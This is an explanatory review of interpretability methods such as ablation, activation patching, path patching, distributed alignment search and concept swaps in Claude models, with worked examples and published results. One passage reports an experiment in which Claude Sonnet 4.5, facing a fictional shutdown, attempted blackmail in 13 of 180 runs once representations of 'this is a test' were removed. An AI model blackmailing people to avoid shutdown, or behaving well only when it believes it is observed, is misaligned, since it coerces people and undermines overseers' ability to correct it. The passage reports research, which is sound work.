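The ablation did not wreck the whole model, since it could still do some tasks. But models can still do easy tasks after many kinds of damage, so the contrast between the first two rows is weaker evidence than it looks. The mathematics result is more informative because the problems are the same in both conditions. The researchers explain this result by saying that a model no longer has to hold an intermediate result in the J-space once it has written it down. However, writing out the steps also divides a hard problem into easy ones, which might protect a model against any disturbance.

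The form of the answer may also partly explain the pattern. In all five tasks where performance held up, the answer is in the prompt or is one of a few fixed labels, whereas most of the seven where it fell require the model to produce its own words. Multiple-choice and trivia questions both test knowledge, but performance fell only on the trivia questions. The exemption protects only the words the model is likely to produce next, so the ablation could have removed answers it was preparing to give a few words later, along with the concepts it was using to reason.

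In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude to describe its stream of consciousness and removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors from the first third of the workspace layers. The responses remained coherent but used far less of the language of experience, while control disturbances of the same size had little effect. The ablation also reduced this language when Claude described other people's experiences, so the removed contents were not specific to its reports about itself.

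### Switching off the broadcast heads

An experimenter can also leave the contents in place and disable the components that carry them. The same researchers zeroed the outputs of the broadcast heads, which are the 1% of middle-layer heads whose weights are best suited to carrying J-lens vectors between positions. For comparison, they also zeroed the outputs of equally large random sets of heads from the same layers.

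In the most affected layers, 67% of the 25 words that the J-lens ranked highest at each position in a normal run stayed in the top 25 without the broadcast heads, compared with 86% without the random heads. Removing the broadcast heads changed the model's preferred next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

The effect on reports was much larger. The researchers added a J-lens vector to the states of the user's message, told the model that someone may have implanted a thought, and asked what it detected. Removing the broadcast heads cut the rate at which the model named the implanted concept from 0.54 to 0.09, while removing random heads did not reduce it. The concept can reach the answer position only through attention, so these figures are good evidence that the broadcast heads carry it. The control is imperfect because the researchers had selected the broadcast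 heads partly for their strong output, so zeroing them may change the residual stream more than zeroing the same number of random heads.

### What losses on many tasks say about breadth

If removing a set of contents impairs seven tasks and suitable controls do not, each task probably depends on something in that set. This does not show that any single content serves more than one task, because each task could depend on a different content.

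| Task | Content it uses in the first network | Content it uses in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Name a famous author | "Spanish" | "Spanish" |
| Give the legs of an animal | "spider" | "spider" |
| Give the word for "hello" | "polite" and a separate copy of "Spanish" outside the subspace | "Spanish" |

Suppose a subspace contains "Spanish", "spider" and "polite". Removing the whole subspace impairs all three tasks in both networks. Only removing "Spanish" alone would reveal that it serves one task in the first network and two in the second. The J-space ablation has the same limitation because it selects its ten vectors separately at each position. It may remove "spider" in a question about webs, but it will remove something else in a translation. The fourteen scores show which tasks depend on verbalisable contents of some kind, but not how many tasks depend on any one content.

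One experiment in the same study came closer to removing a single content. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. The researchers removed the J-lens vectors for about thirty words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", which together represent the idea that the situation is a test. The share of responses in which Claude wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

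The content thus affected both what the model said about its situation and what it did, but these may not be two separate uses. Claude reasons in writing before it acts, so once it has written "this is a test", it can read that sentence and act on it. A single consumer that puts the idea into words could account for both changes.

Removing one content, even cleanly, cannot measure breadth, because breadth depends on how consumers respond to a new value. If "Spanish" is removed and not replaced, the question "What is this language's word for 'hello'?" has no correct answer.

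## Activation patching: how replacing a content tests its use

If an experimenter replaces "Spanish" with "French" instead of removing it, the question about "hello" again has a correct answer, "Bonjour". The experimenter can then predict a specific new output that damage alone is unlikely to produce, whereas with ablation they can predict only that performance will get worse. Different hypotheses about what the state means usually predict different outputs.

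Replacement also lets the experimenter choose which content to vary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations encode that the sentence is in English, that it concerns the Colosseum and that it states a location. Ablating them could disturb any of these. Patching in an activation from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching in one from an Italian version of the sentence changes the language.

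### The procedure, worked through on a sum

The basic experiment takes three runs:

1. Run the donor prompt and store the activation at the chosen site.
2. Run the recipient prompt and record its normal output.
3. Run the recipient again, overwrite the activation at that site with the donor's, let the rest of the run proceed, and compare the output with the prediction.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose a researcher thinks that a location L in the network holds x + y and that later components add z. The recipient computes 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 and the donor computes 5 + 1 + 7 = 13. The donor's partial sum is 6, so patching L should make the recipient output 6 + 4 = 10, which neither run produces without the patch. Other hypotheses about L lead to other predictions.

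| What L holds | Output with donor 5 + 1 + 7 | Output with donor 5 + 1 + 8 |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 10 | 10 |
| x | 12 | 12 |
| y | 7 | 7 |
| z | 12 | 13 |
| The complete sum | 13 | 14 |
| Nothing that later components use | 9 | 9 |

If the output with the original donor were 12, L might hold either x or z. Changing the donor's last number to 8 distinguishes the two possibilities. Researchers who study networks with a built-in workspace choose donors similarly to tell whether a module relays a finished answer or combines a message with information it stores. A single output of 10 is still not conclusive, because L might hold x + 1, which is also 6 for this donor. Patching studies therefore use many pairs of prompts.

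### Patching a whole activation

The coarsest version replaces the entire residual stream at one layer and position, or the entire output of one attention head or MLP block. If the output changes, something that differs between the two prompts passes through this site and influences the answer. The experiment does not show which later component uses it, because they all receive the changed vector. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two circuits that look the same under this test. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B also reads from A and strengthens or weakens the effect.

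The direction of patching matters too. Suppose the model gives the right answer on a clean prompt and fails on a corrupted one. *Denoising* copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether this restores the right answer, and *noising* copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether this breaks it.

| Circuit | Denoising A or B alone | Noising A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
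| The answer needs both A and B | Does not restore the answer | Breaks the answer |
| The answer needs either A or B | Restores the answer | Does not break the answer |

Noising therefore misses a component that has a backup, and denoising misses one that works only together with another. A swap between Spanish and French differs from both because each prompt is intact. If the model keeps two copies of "Spanish" and the experimenter replaces only one, the consumer receives conflicting contents and its answer may not change, so the experimenter has to patch both copies at once.

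### Path patching, which isolates one consumer

*Path patching* changes a content for one consumer while the others go on receiving the original. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it to study how GPT-2 small completes the earlier sentence about Mary and John, in which "John" appears twice. The method sends the donor's version of one component's output, the sender's, to a chosen receiver:

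1. Run the donor and the recipient, and store their activations.
2. Run the recipient with the sender's output from the donor, hold the other attention heads at their normal values, and record the input that now reaches the receiver.
3. Run the recipient again, give the recorded input to the receiver alone, and let everything after it proceed.

Wang and colleagues had already found the three heads that copy "Mary" to the output. To find which components direct those heads to the right name, they took donor activations from the same sentence with three unrelated names and patched them into the path from each earlier head to the copying heads' queries. A head's query is the part of its input that determines which positions it attends to. Patching the path from any of four earlier heads reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". The experiment showed which heads send the information,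 which heads receive it, and that the receiving heads use it through their queries.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths by giving each consumer its own copy of its input. For instance, a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, computes

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

Here x appears four times, once for each path from input to output. Changing x only where it appears in the f₀(x) inside f₁ tests whether f₁ uses f₀'s output. Each additional layer doubles the number of paths, so 24 such layers would have about 16.8 million.

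Researchers used the method to test a standard account of *induction heads*, which help a model continue a phrase it has seen earlier in the text. In this account, one earlier head supplies the token that came before each position, and the induction heads read everything else directly from the tokens. In a model with two layers of attention heads, these paths explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on prediction errors. Letting the other first-layer heads pass on information about the same tokens raised the share to 48.6%. Even in a very small model, a component may get its information by many more routes than a plausible account includes.

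### Mapping the consumers of one content

A researcher could map which components use "Spanish" by keeping the sender fixed, for example as the language direction in the stream at the last word of the passage, and repeating path patching with every later component as the receiver. If she holds all other components at their normal values in step 2, a single run records the new input to every receiver, which shows which receivers react to the change. She needs a separate final run for each receiver to find out whether its reaction affects the answer.

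With R receivers, each pair of prompts therefore takes 3 + R runs: the donor, the recipient, the recording run and R final runs. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. If the site is the stream after layer 6, there are 78 receivers, so each pair takes 81 runs. Five tasks with 100 pairs each would take 40,500 runs. In a model with 80 layers of 64 heads and a site halfway up, the same tasks would involve 2,600 receivers and take about 1.3 million runs. Testing each head's query, key and value inputs separately would almost triple that number. Faster approximations, such as attribution patching, can first narrow down the list of receivers.

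Adding up the results for individual receivers can be misleading. If either of two receivers is enough to raise the score of "Bonjour" by 3, patching both may still raise it only by 3. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, propose a direct test for such interactions. Let Y(u, v) be the score when component A outputs u and component B outputs v, with 0 standing for either component's normal output. They calculate

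T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0),

which is zero if the two effects add up. In the example, T = 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3. Patching one component at a time cannot give T, because it never supplies Y(u, v).

Kadu and colleagues ran this test on the "Mary" circuit, taking one of the four directing heads as A and one of the three copying heads as B. Within a run, T was typically 2.62% of the copying head's usual effect and at most 17.4% (both figures are medians across runs). The effects of these heads were therefore nearly additive. This is consistent with the finding that the directing heads change what the copying heads write, because the test fixes the copying head's output.

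### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues call the patch in the sum example an *interchange intervention*. They state the hypothesis as a causal model, a small program with named variables, and match each variable to a location in the network. Making the same replacement in both should then produce the same output. If x, y and z are digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of recipient and donor. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs on which the program and the patched network give the same output. The program is a *causal abstraction* of the network if the outputs match on every pair, for each variable and its matched location.

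The researchers applied interchange interventions to networks trained to judge the logical relation between sentences with words such as "every" and "no". A network based on BERT scored 88.5% on the task, and the interventions showed that it partly followed the tree-structured logic used to label the sentences. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 46.3% and showed no such structure.

A test of breadth fits this framework well. The travel agency's table of correct outputs is a causal model in which one variable, the destination, feeds three modules. High accuracy for all three would show that the network uses the state as a destination. In a language model with a single output, an interchange intervention doesn't distinguish between the components after the site, but combining it with path patching can reveal which one reads the state. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) formally links the two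 methods by defining recursive interchange interventions, in which the experimenter inserts a value from a run she has already altered. The last step of path patching is an intervention of this kind.

### Learning which part of a state to patch

A content rarely fills a whole vector. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns a subspace to patch. If the columns of a matrix P are perpendicular directions of length 1, the patched state is

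h′ = h_recipient + P Pᵀ (h_donor − h_recipient).

Training adjusts P to make the patched outputs match the causal model's as closely as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher has to choose the number of directions, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns the number too.

DAS found subspaces that matched a causal model perfectly in two small experiments. In one, the variable was whether one word entails another. Closer inspection showed that the subspace for this variable could be split into parts that represented the identities of the two words. Later components might therefore have computed the relation from those identities. A perfect score can show that a subspace determines the right answer without showing that the subspace holds the content already computed.

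DAS locates a content within a state more precisely than these other methods, but researchers choose its P by whether the patch succeeds. J-lens swaps instead take their directions from a readout computed on other prompts.

### Donors and metrics

Experimenters can make the corrupted prompt by adding random noise to the input vectors of key words or by replacing those words with similar ones. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods. When they added noise, the MLP blocks around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL seemed especially important for recalling facts. The peak in the patching effect was only a fifth to a half as high when they replaced words instead.

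Noise may exaggerate some results because it disrupts the network. In the "Mary" task, the copying heads normally give 58% of their attention to the correct name. With noise added to the second "John", they gave 26% to the correct name and 21% to the other. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words rather than adding noise whenever possible.

They also recommend measuring the difference between the scores of two answers, because a probability cannot fall below zero. In one test, the corrupted run gave "Mary" a probability of only 3%, so a component could lower it only slightly. The experiment missed one of two heads that work against the correct name when it measured probability, but found both when it measured the score difference.

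The choice of words to change also mattered. Changing the second "John" missed most of the copying heads, but changing the two names in the first clause revealed all three with almost every technique. A patch can trace only what differs between the donor and the recipient. This helps researchers isolate one content, but it also makes a negative result with one kind of donor weak evidence that a component does not use the content.

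### Waking a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a subspace patch can work through a route the network does not normally use. In the paper's toy example, a network copies its input x. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the middle number plus the last, so x normally reaches the output through the last number alone.

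Suppose the recipient's state is (1, 0, 1), the donor's is (5, 0, 5), and an experimenter patches the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The patched state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had replaced x, even though the last number is still 1. The patch changes the output because the direction combines a number that varies with x but doesn't affect the output with a number that affects the output but is normally 0.

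Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small. It seemed to encode the order of the names in the "Mary" task, but it was in an MLP block that contributes almost nothing to that task. They also found a direction for name order in the residual stream and confirmed its role with further experiments. They consider patching in the residual stream less prone to this illusion.

The developers of DAS reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing the part that the next weights ignore and checking whether the patch still works. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied this test to (0, 0, 1), an undisputed correct direction in the toy network. The output fell from 5 to 1.8, so this direction would fail the test. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the dormant direction. Wu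 and colleagues note that the original code also rescales the remaining part to length 1, but both directions then give 5. In this example, the test cannot identify the correct direction with or without rescaling.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Directions in the MLP blocks produced the predicted answer on at most 4.2% of pairs, compared with about 70% for a direction in the residual stream. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and did not test it on others. These are good reasons to require correct answers on new pairs. Such a test of breadth would have rejected a direction that succeeds 4% of the time, but the dormant direction in the toy network would still pass, because it gives the right answer for every input.

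In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing each learned patch with a patch of the whole state at the same site. Suppose the donor's state differs from the recipient's by (1, 0) and the output depends only on the second number. Patching the whole state has no effect, but patching only the direction (1, 1)/√2 adds (0.5, 0.5) and changes the output by 0.5, an effect the network itself never transmits.

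In six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At the last state before the output, DAS trained in the usual way typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of replacing the entire input, depending on the model. DAS trained to match the effect of replacing the input came within a median of 3% of it. Most of the excess therefore came from the training objective, and a larger effect is not better evidence that a subspace carries the content. Comparing DAS with whole-state patching does not reveal every dormant direction. In the copying network, patching the whole state also gives 5, because x passes through that state.

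### States that the network never produces

A patch can also create a state unlike any that occurs naturally. Suppose a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common methods, including DAS, produce states that diverge from the natural ones.

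They consider it harmless for many purposes if later components ignore the difference, but not if it activates a hidden pathway. In one of their examples, a neuron outputs

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

Suppose a neuron outputs 0 for every natural state of two classes, A and B. An experimenter tries to turn the B state (0, 0, 1, 0) into an A state by adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The neuron now outputs 0.5, and this alone makes the network answer "A". The experimenter predicted this answer, but no natural A state produces it by activating this neuron.

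Divergence can also cause a test to underestimate breadth. Grant and colleagues describe a patched state that gives the intended answer in one context and a wrong answer in another, where the network would normally answer correctly. In a test with several tasks, the wrong answer could suggest that a consumer does not use the content even if it does.

One partial remedy is to train alignments that keep patched states close to natural states with the intended content. In a small artificial network, this reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%, and the alignments worked better on unfamiliar classes. Smaller divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out. Whole-state patching at one position inserts a vector that occurred in the donor run, but the surrounding positions still come from the recipient, so the combination may be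 unnatural.

### Several explanations for the same results

Even when the states are natural, more than one explanation may fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that in small networks several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour and one circuit can have several interpretations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a similar test on pretrained language models. Researchers tried every subset of a chosen group of neurons and found that alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

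This problem is worse because researchers can choose how a program's variables correspond to a network's states. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the correspondence can be arbitrarily complex. Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that this restriction is disputed, although its authors knew of no causal variable with a non-linear code in a pretrained large language model. Linear maps are preferable for questions about availability because, like linear probes, they find contents that a later component could read directly.

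More interventions can also rule out explanations. Suppose again that components A and B carry copies of "Spanish" and either is enough for the answer. "Only A matters" and "only B matters" both predict every normal output. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains, interventions on single components can distinguish the two explanations. If an experimenter makes A signal "Spanish" during a French passage, the answer becomes "Spanish", which refutes "only B matters". Doing the same with B refutes "only A matters".

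This uncertainty matters more when the consumers are components than when they are tasks. Two circuits can differ in their details and still both show that a task depends on the state, but if components are being counted, choosing the wrong circuit means counting the wrong ones. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, add that interventions support claims about their effects on the prompts tested, while claims about what an untested intervention would have done remain largely unverifiable. Successful patching on five tasks is therefore limited evidence that a sixth task uses the state.

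### Controls for a patching study of availability

Kadu and colleagues recommend setting the hypotheses and criteria before the outputs can influence them. The following controls address the main sources of error in a study that replaces "Spanish" with "French".

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| The predicted answer for each consumer, using donors that separate rival hypotheses | One output may fit several contents |
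| Normal answers to both the Spanish and the French prompts | A consumer that cannot do the task cannot be tested on it |
| Patches between two Spanish passages | The language stays the same, so a changed answer points to damage or another content |
| Patches from Spanish to French and from French to Spanish, with known copies patched together | A remaining copy can hide use |
| Random patches that change the state by the same amount | Some tasks may be sensitive to any disturbance |
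| The effect of patching the whole state at the same site | A learned direction can exceed what the network transmits |
| Results on prompts and tasks that played no part in choosing the direction | Training can fit particular examples |
| The distance between patched states and natural French states | An unnatural state can activate hidden pathways |
| The share of correct new answers as well as the change in scores | Scores can move a long way without changing an answer |
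| Every consumer tested, including failures, with path patching for claims about components | Breadth needs a complete list, and success on several tasks may depend on one component |

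## Swapping one concept across many tasks in Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, reports the fullest test so far of whether a large deployed model uses the same content for many tasks. Anthropic researchers replaced one concept with another inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked whether its answers changed to fit the new concept. Dehaene and Naccache remark that exchanging contents in this way "remains a dream for neuroscientists".

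### How a swap works

Activation patching copies a state from a donor run. A swap needs no donor, because it uses directions from the J-lens, which the researchers had computed from other prompts. Suppose an experimenter wants to replace "France", the source, with "China", the target. She takes the J-lens vectors for the two words, v_s and v_t, and makes them the columns of a matrix V. She then reads two coordinates from the state h,

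c = V†h,

where V† is the pseudoinverse of V. The coordinates are the amounts of the two vectors whose sum comes closest to h. She exchanges the two numbers, an operation written σ, and adds the difference to the state:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c).

Everything in h that is perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

The pseudoinverse is needed because the vectors for related words overlap. Suppose "France" is (1, 0, 0), "China" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the state is (5.6, 0.8, 2), which is 5 times "France" plus 1 times "China" plus other content along the third axis. The dot products of the state with the two vectors are 5.6 and 4.0, which makes China look almost as prominent as France. The pseudoinverse recovers the actual amounts, 5 and 1. Swapping them changes the state to (4, 4, 2), which is 1 times "France" plus 5 times "China", and leaves the third number unchanged.

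The change to the state can also be written as

(c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s).

The size of the change therefore depends on how much more strongly the state represents the source than the target. The gap in the example is 4. With coordinates of 0.3 and 0.1, the gap would have been 0.2, and the same procedure would have changed the state only a twentieth as much.

The researchers also tried swaps at double strength, which in the example change the coordinates to −3 for "France" and 9 for "China". The model may never produce such a state by itself, so an answer that changes only at double strength is weaker evidence that the model normally uses these coordinates.

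### One country, several questions

To test for broad use, the researchers wrote prompts that ask for different facts about the same thing, such as "the capital of France is" and "France is on the continent of". For each prompt, they made the same swap of "France" for "China" at every token position across a band of middle layers. Claude gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, adds a question about the currency, which Claude answered with the yuan. The breadth of the swapped content across these four tasks is 4/4.

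The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. Each category had four items, giving 12 ordered pairs of source and target, so the 16 questions produced 192 trials. A trial succeeded if the correct answer for the target item became the model's top prediction, which happened in 76 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength.

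Success rates varied widely by category. At normal strength, swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, an average of 3.5 of the four questions per pair. Swaps between number words failed in all 48 trials. The other 34 successes came from months, where swaps sometimes worked, and animals, where they rarely did.

When a swap failed, Claude usually gave the correct answer for the original item, and the answer for the new one often appeared further down its list of predictions. This suggests that many of these swaps pushed the model in the right direction but not far enough. If the edit had simply damaged the model, its answers should have become less sensible.

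The swap results show that the circuits behind the four answers about France accept "China" in a common format, which is an important part of what global availability requires, but they do not show that these circuits read the same state. Anthropic argues that the answers must depend on one shared representation, since the swap could have changed only one answer if each question had relied on its own copy. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the researchers made the swap at every position and in many layers, which would have changed any number of copies that used the same direction.

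This matters because of the word order. In "the capital of France is", the model has already processed "capital" when it reaches "France", so it may form a separate version of the content for each question, all encoded in the same way.

### Why some concepts did not swap

The researchers could predict which swaps would work from how strongly the source concept was present beforehand. They measured this with the *workspace loading*, the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the concept's J-lens vector, averaged over the positions of the item and the answer in a normal run. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest.

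Part of this correlation probably comes from the method rather than from the model using concepts more widely when it represents them more strongly. If "France" has a high coordinate, exchanging it with "China" changes the state a lot. If "three" has a coordinate near zero, exchanging it with "five" changes almost nothing, and the answer is likely to stay the same whatever the model does with numbers. Trials with a low loading are therefore weak tests of use. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by making the edits equally large for all concepts and checking whether the loading still predicts success.

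The researchers offer two interpretations of the failures on number words. Claude may compute relations between small numbers outside the J-space, in which case these contents are not in the workspace at all. Or it may represent them along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for the corresponding words, in which case they could be as widely available as countries, and the experimenters edited the wrong direction.

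Other swaps in the same study show that the J-lens can find usable directions for at least some numbers. In the sum "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", whose intermediate results are 21 and 42, the researchers swapped 42 for 63. The probability of 70, the correct result of 63 + 7, rose sharply. Swapping 21 for 63 had the same effect on 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. But swapping the original operands, 4 and 17, had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to take place outside the J-space. Both interpretations of the failures could therefore be right for different numbers or different steps of a calculation.

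There is also direct evidence that the J-lens misses concepts because of its vocabulary. It has one vector per token, but a name such as "Tchaikovsky" takes several tokens. The researchers therefore built a second set of directions, called the *template lens*. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word without containing it. The researchers averaged the model's states at the ends of these passages, subtracted the average for the other words and corrected for the directions in which states generally vary most.

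When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, Claude answered "Russian". Swapping the template vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first tokens of the two names did not produce this change. Across 112 pairs of concepts, J-lens swaps worked much less often when the concept took more than one token, while template swaps worked no less often. A failed J-lens swap is therefore poor evidence that a concept is unavailable, especially if the concept has no single-token name.

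### A readable content that only some tasks use

In the experiment with Spanish passages, the researchers tested one concept, the passage's language, on four types of task. They asked Claude to name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, and judge whether the passage switches languages partway through. The passages never state what language they are in. The researchers swapped the name of the language for another one across the tokens of the question.

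| Task | Normal response | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language switches, with a French sentence inserted | Yes | Yes |

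The researchers repeated this with eight passages. The answers to the first four questions followed the swap in essentially every trial, but the swap had little effect on continuing the passage or detecting a switch. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens readouts about equally often in all conditions, so the readouts alone gave no reason to expect that the content mattered for naming an author but not for writing the next sentence.

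This is the clearest case so far of content that is decodable but unused, because the successful tasks serve as a control for the unsuccessful ones. When an edit has no effect, the reason could be that the experimenter chose the wrong direction or made too small a change. Here, the same kind of edit to the same content changed "Hola" to "Bonjour", so the direction does carry something that the model can use as the language of the passage.

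Claude must have some information about the language when it continues the passage, perhaps from the Spanish words themselves, but it does not seem to get this information from the J-space at the question's tokens.

That last qualification matters because the researchers did not edit the states at the passage's own tokens, so attention heads could still have carried information about Spanish from those tokens to the point where the continuation begins. The experiment shows that continuing the passage does not depend on the language's name at the edited positions. Swapping the name at the passage's tokens as well would be a stronger test of whether continuation uses the J-space at all.

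The "Yes" in the last row is harder to interpret than the fluent Spanish above it, because a swap exchanges the Spanish and French coordinates rather than overwriting one with the other. If the state at the question represents both languages, Spanish for most of the passage and French for the inserted sentence, then after the swap it still represents both, with their roles reversed, and "Yes" is still correct. A consumer that used this state perfectly would therefore give the same answer as one that did not use it. Swapping Spanish for a third language would have the same problem, because the passage would still appear to contain two languages. A better test would set both coordinates to the same language, so that a consumer relying on them should answer "No".

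### A count that appears when a question needs it

In the experiment with Spanish passages, the content was in the readout whether or not the task depended on it. The researchers also found a case in which Claude uses information that is absent from the readout until a question calls for it. When a language model continues a text with lines of roughly equal width, it has to track how many characters are in the current line. The researchers showed Claude such passages and asked it to continue the text, state the line width, or give the first letter of the width written as a word. For each task, they swapped numbers in the forties for the corresponding numbers in the sixties at every position.

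For one passage, the results were as follows.

| Task | Numbers in the readout | Normal response | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Breaks the line at about the right place | Breaks it at the same place |
| State the width | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the width | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The pattern was similar across eleven passages. Numbers were almost entirely absent when Claude continued the text, more common when it had to state the width, and most common when it had to find the first letter. The first-letter task is useful evidence because its answer is not a number. The model has to turn "forty-six" into "F", and after the swap it turns a number in the sixties into "S", which a consumer that only passed on a finished answer could not do.

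The swap did not move the line break, but this is weaker evidence because the J-space held almost no trace of a number to exchange, so the edit was probably small. The stronger evidence is that Claude broke its lines at about the right width while the readout contained no count. Claude must have had information about the width in some other form, and it evidently produced a second, verbalisable form when the question required one.

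A separate experiment supports the idea that a property can have two forms in the same model. The researchers asked Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was written in Python, or that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense. They measured how strongly the J-lens registered the name of the imagined property. They also built a probe for the property from real examples and removed the J-space part of the probe's direction. The experiment covered four kinds of property, with 24 examples of each.

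The instruction to imagine raised the property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations but moved the probe by no more than about one, whereas text that really had the property moved the probe by three to six. In some cases the reverse happened, as when a real past-tense sentence strongly affected the probe while "past" remained far down the J-lens ranking. A researcher who relied on the J-lens would conclude that Claude did not represent the tense, even though the probe would indicate that it did.

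### Changing a step that Claude never writes

In the experiments on France and line width, the text includes the content or makes it easy to compute, and some of the questions ask for it directly. The researchers also tested content that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8". The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changes the answer to "6".

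Across 50 two-hop questions of this kind, with each replacement chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the appropriate new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. It also worked on a rhyme that Claude had planned. After a line ending in "night", the model normally wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Replacing the planned "fight" with "light" before the model reached the end of the line changed "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned word affected the choice of an earlier one.

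The vector for "spider" may already contain some of the vector for "8", and the vector for "ant" some of the vector for "6". Replacing "spider" with "ant" could then accidentally add some of "6" to the state and change the answer, even if no later component retrieves the number of legs an ant has.

To check whether "ant" worked only because its vector contained some of "6", the researchers swapped the intermediate concepts in one set of runs and the answers in another, at varying layers. If it did, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed the answer.

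The arithmetic swaps are also evidence against the same explanation. The experimenters replaced both 21 and 42 with 63, which led to 133 in one case and 70 in the other. If the vector for 63 had contained a ready-made answer, it should have favoured the same number both times. The different results make sense if later components use the inserted number to complete the remaining steps of the calculation.

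### Dividing a concept into two parts

Even if J-lens vectors affect the answer, other parts of the residual stream might do so just as well. To test this, the researchers found directions for concepts without using the J-lens, split each into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped the two parts separately.

In the first comparison, which tested verbal report, Claude had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. To get a direction for each item, the researchers prompted the model with "Tell me about" and the item's name, recorded its state just before it responded, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. The J-space component, a combination of up to 16 J-lens vectors, contained a median of only 6–7% of the direction's variance. The researchers scaled all the edits to the same size so that this smaller component was not at a disadvantage.

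For the second comparison, they used 90 two-hop questions and built a probe for each unstated concept. They averaged the model's states over prompts that hint at the concept in different ways and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. This makes the direction less likely to depend on a particular wording or answer. Here the J-space component, with up to 25 vectors, typically contained 10–15% of the variance.

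| What the researchers swapped | New item among the five likeliest reports (%) | New answer ranked first in two-hop questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88 | 60 |
| J-space component of the separate direction | 59 | 61 |
| Remainder | 5 | 28 |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held at their normal values | 0 | 6 |

The two columns use different standards of success, so their figures cannot be compared directly. In both, the small J-space component had a much greater effect than the remainder. A probe would easily find the concept in either part, and the remainder contains most of the variance that distinguishes the concept from others. Judging a signal's importance by its size would therefore have given the wrong answer.

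The comparison for verbal report is partly circular. The J-lens selects directions because they tend to make the model produce particular words, and the test measures whether the model becomes more likely to produce those words. The two-hop comparison mostly avoids this problem, because a vector that promotes the word "ant" would not obviously promote "6" unless later components use it to work out how many legs an ant has.

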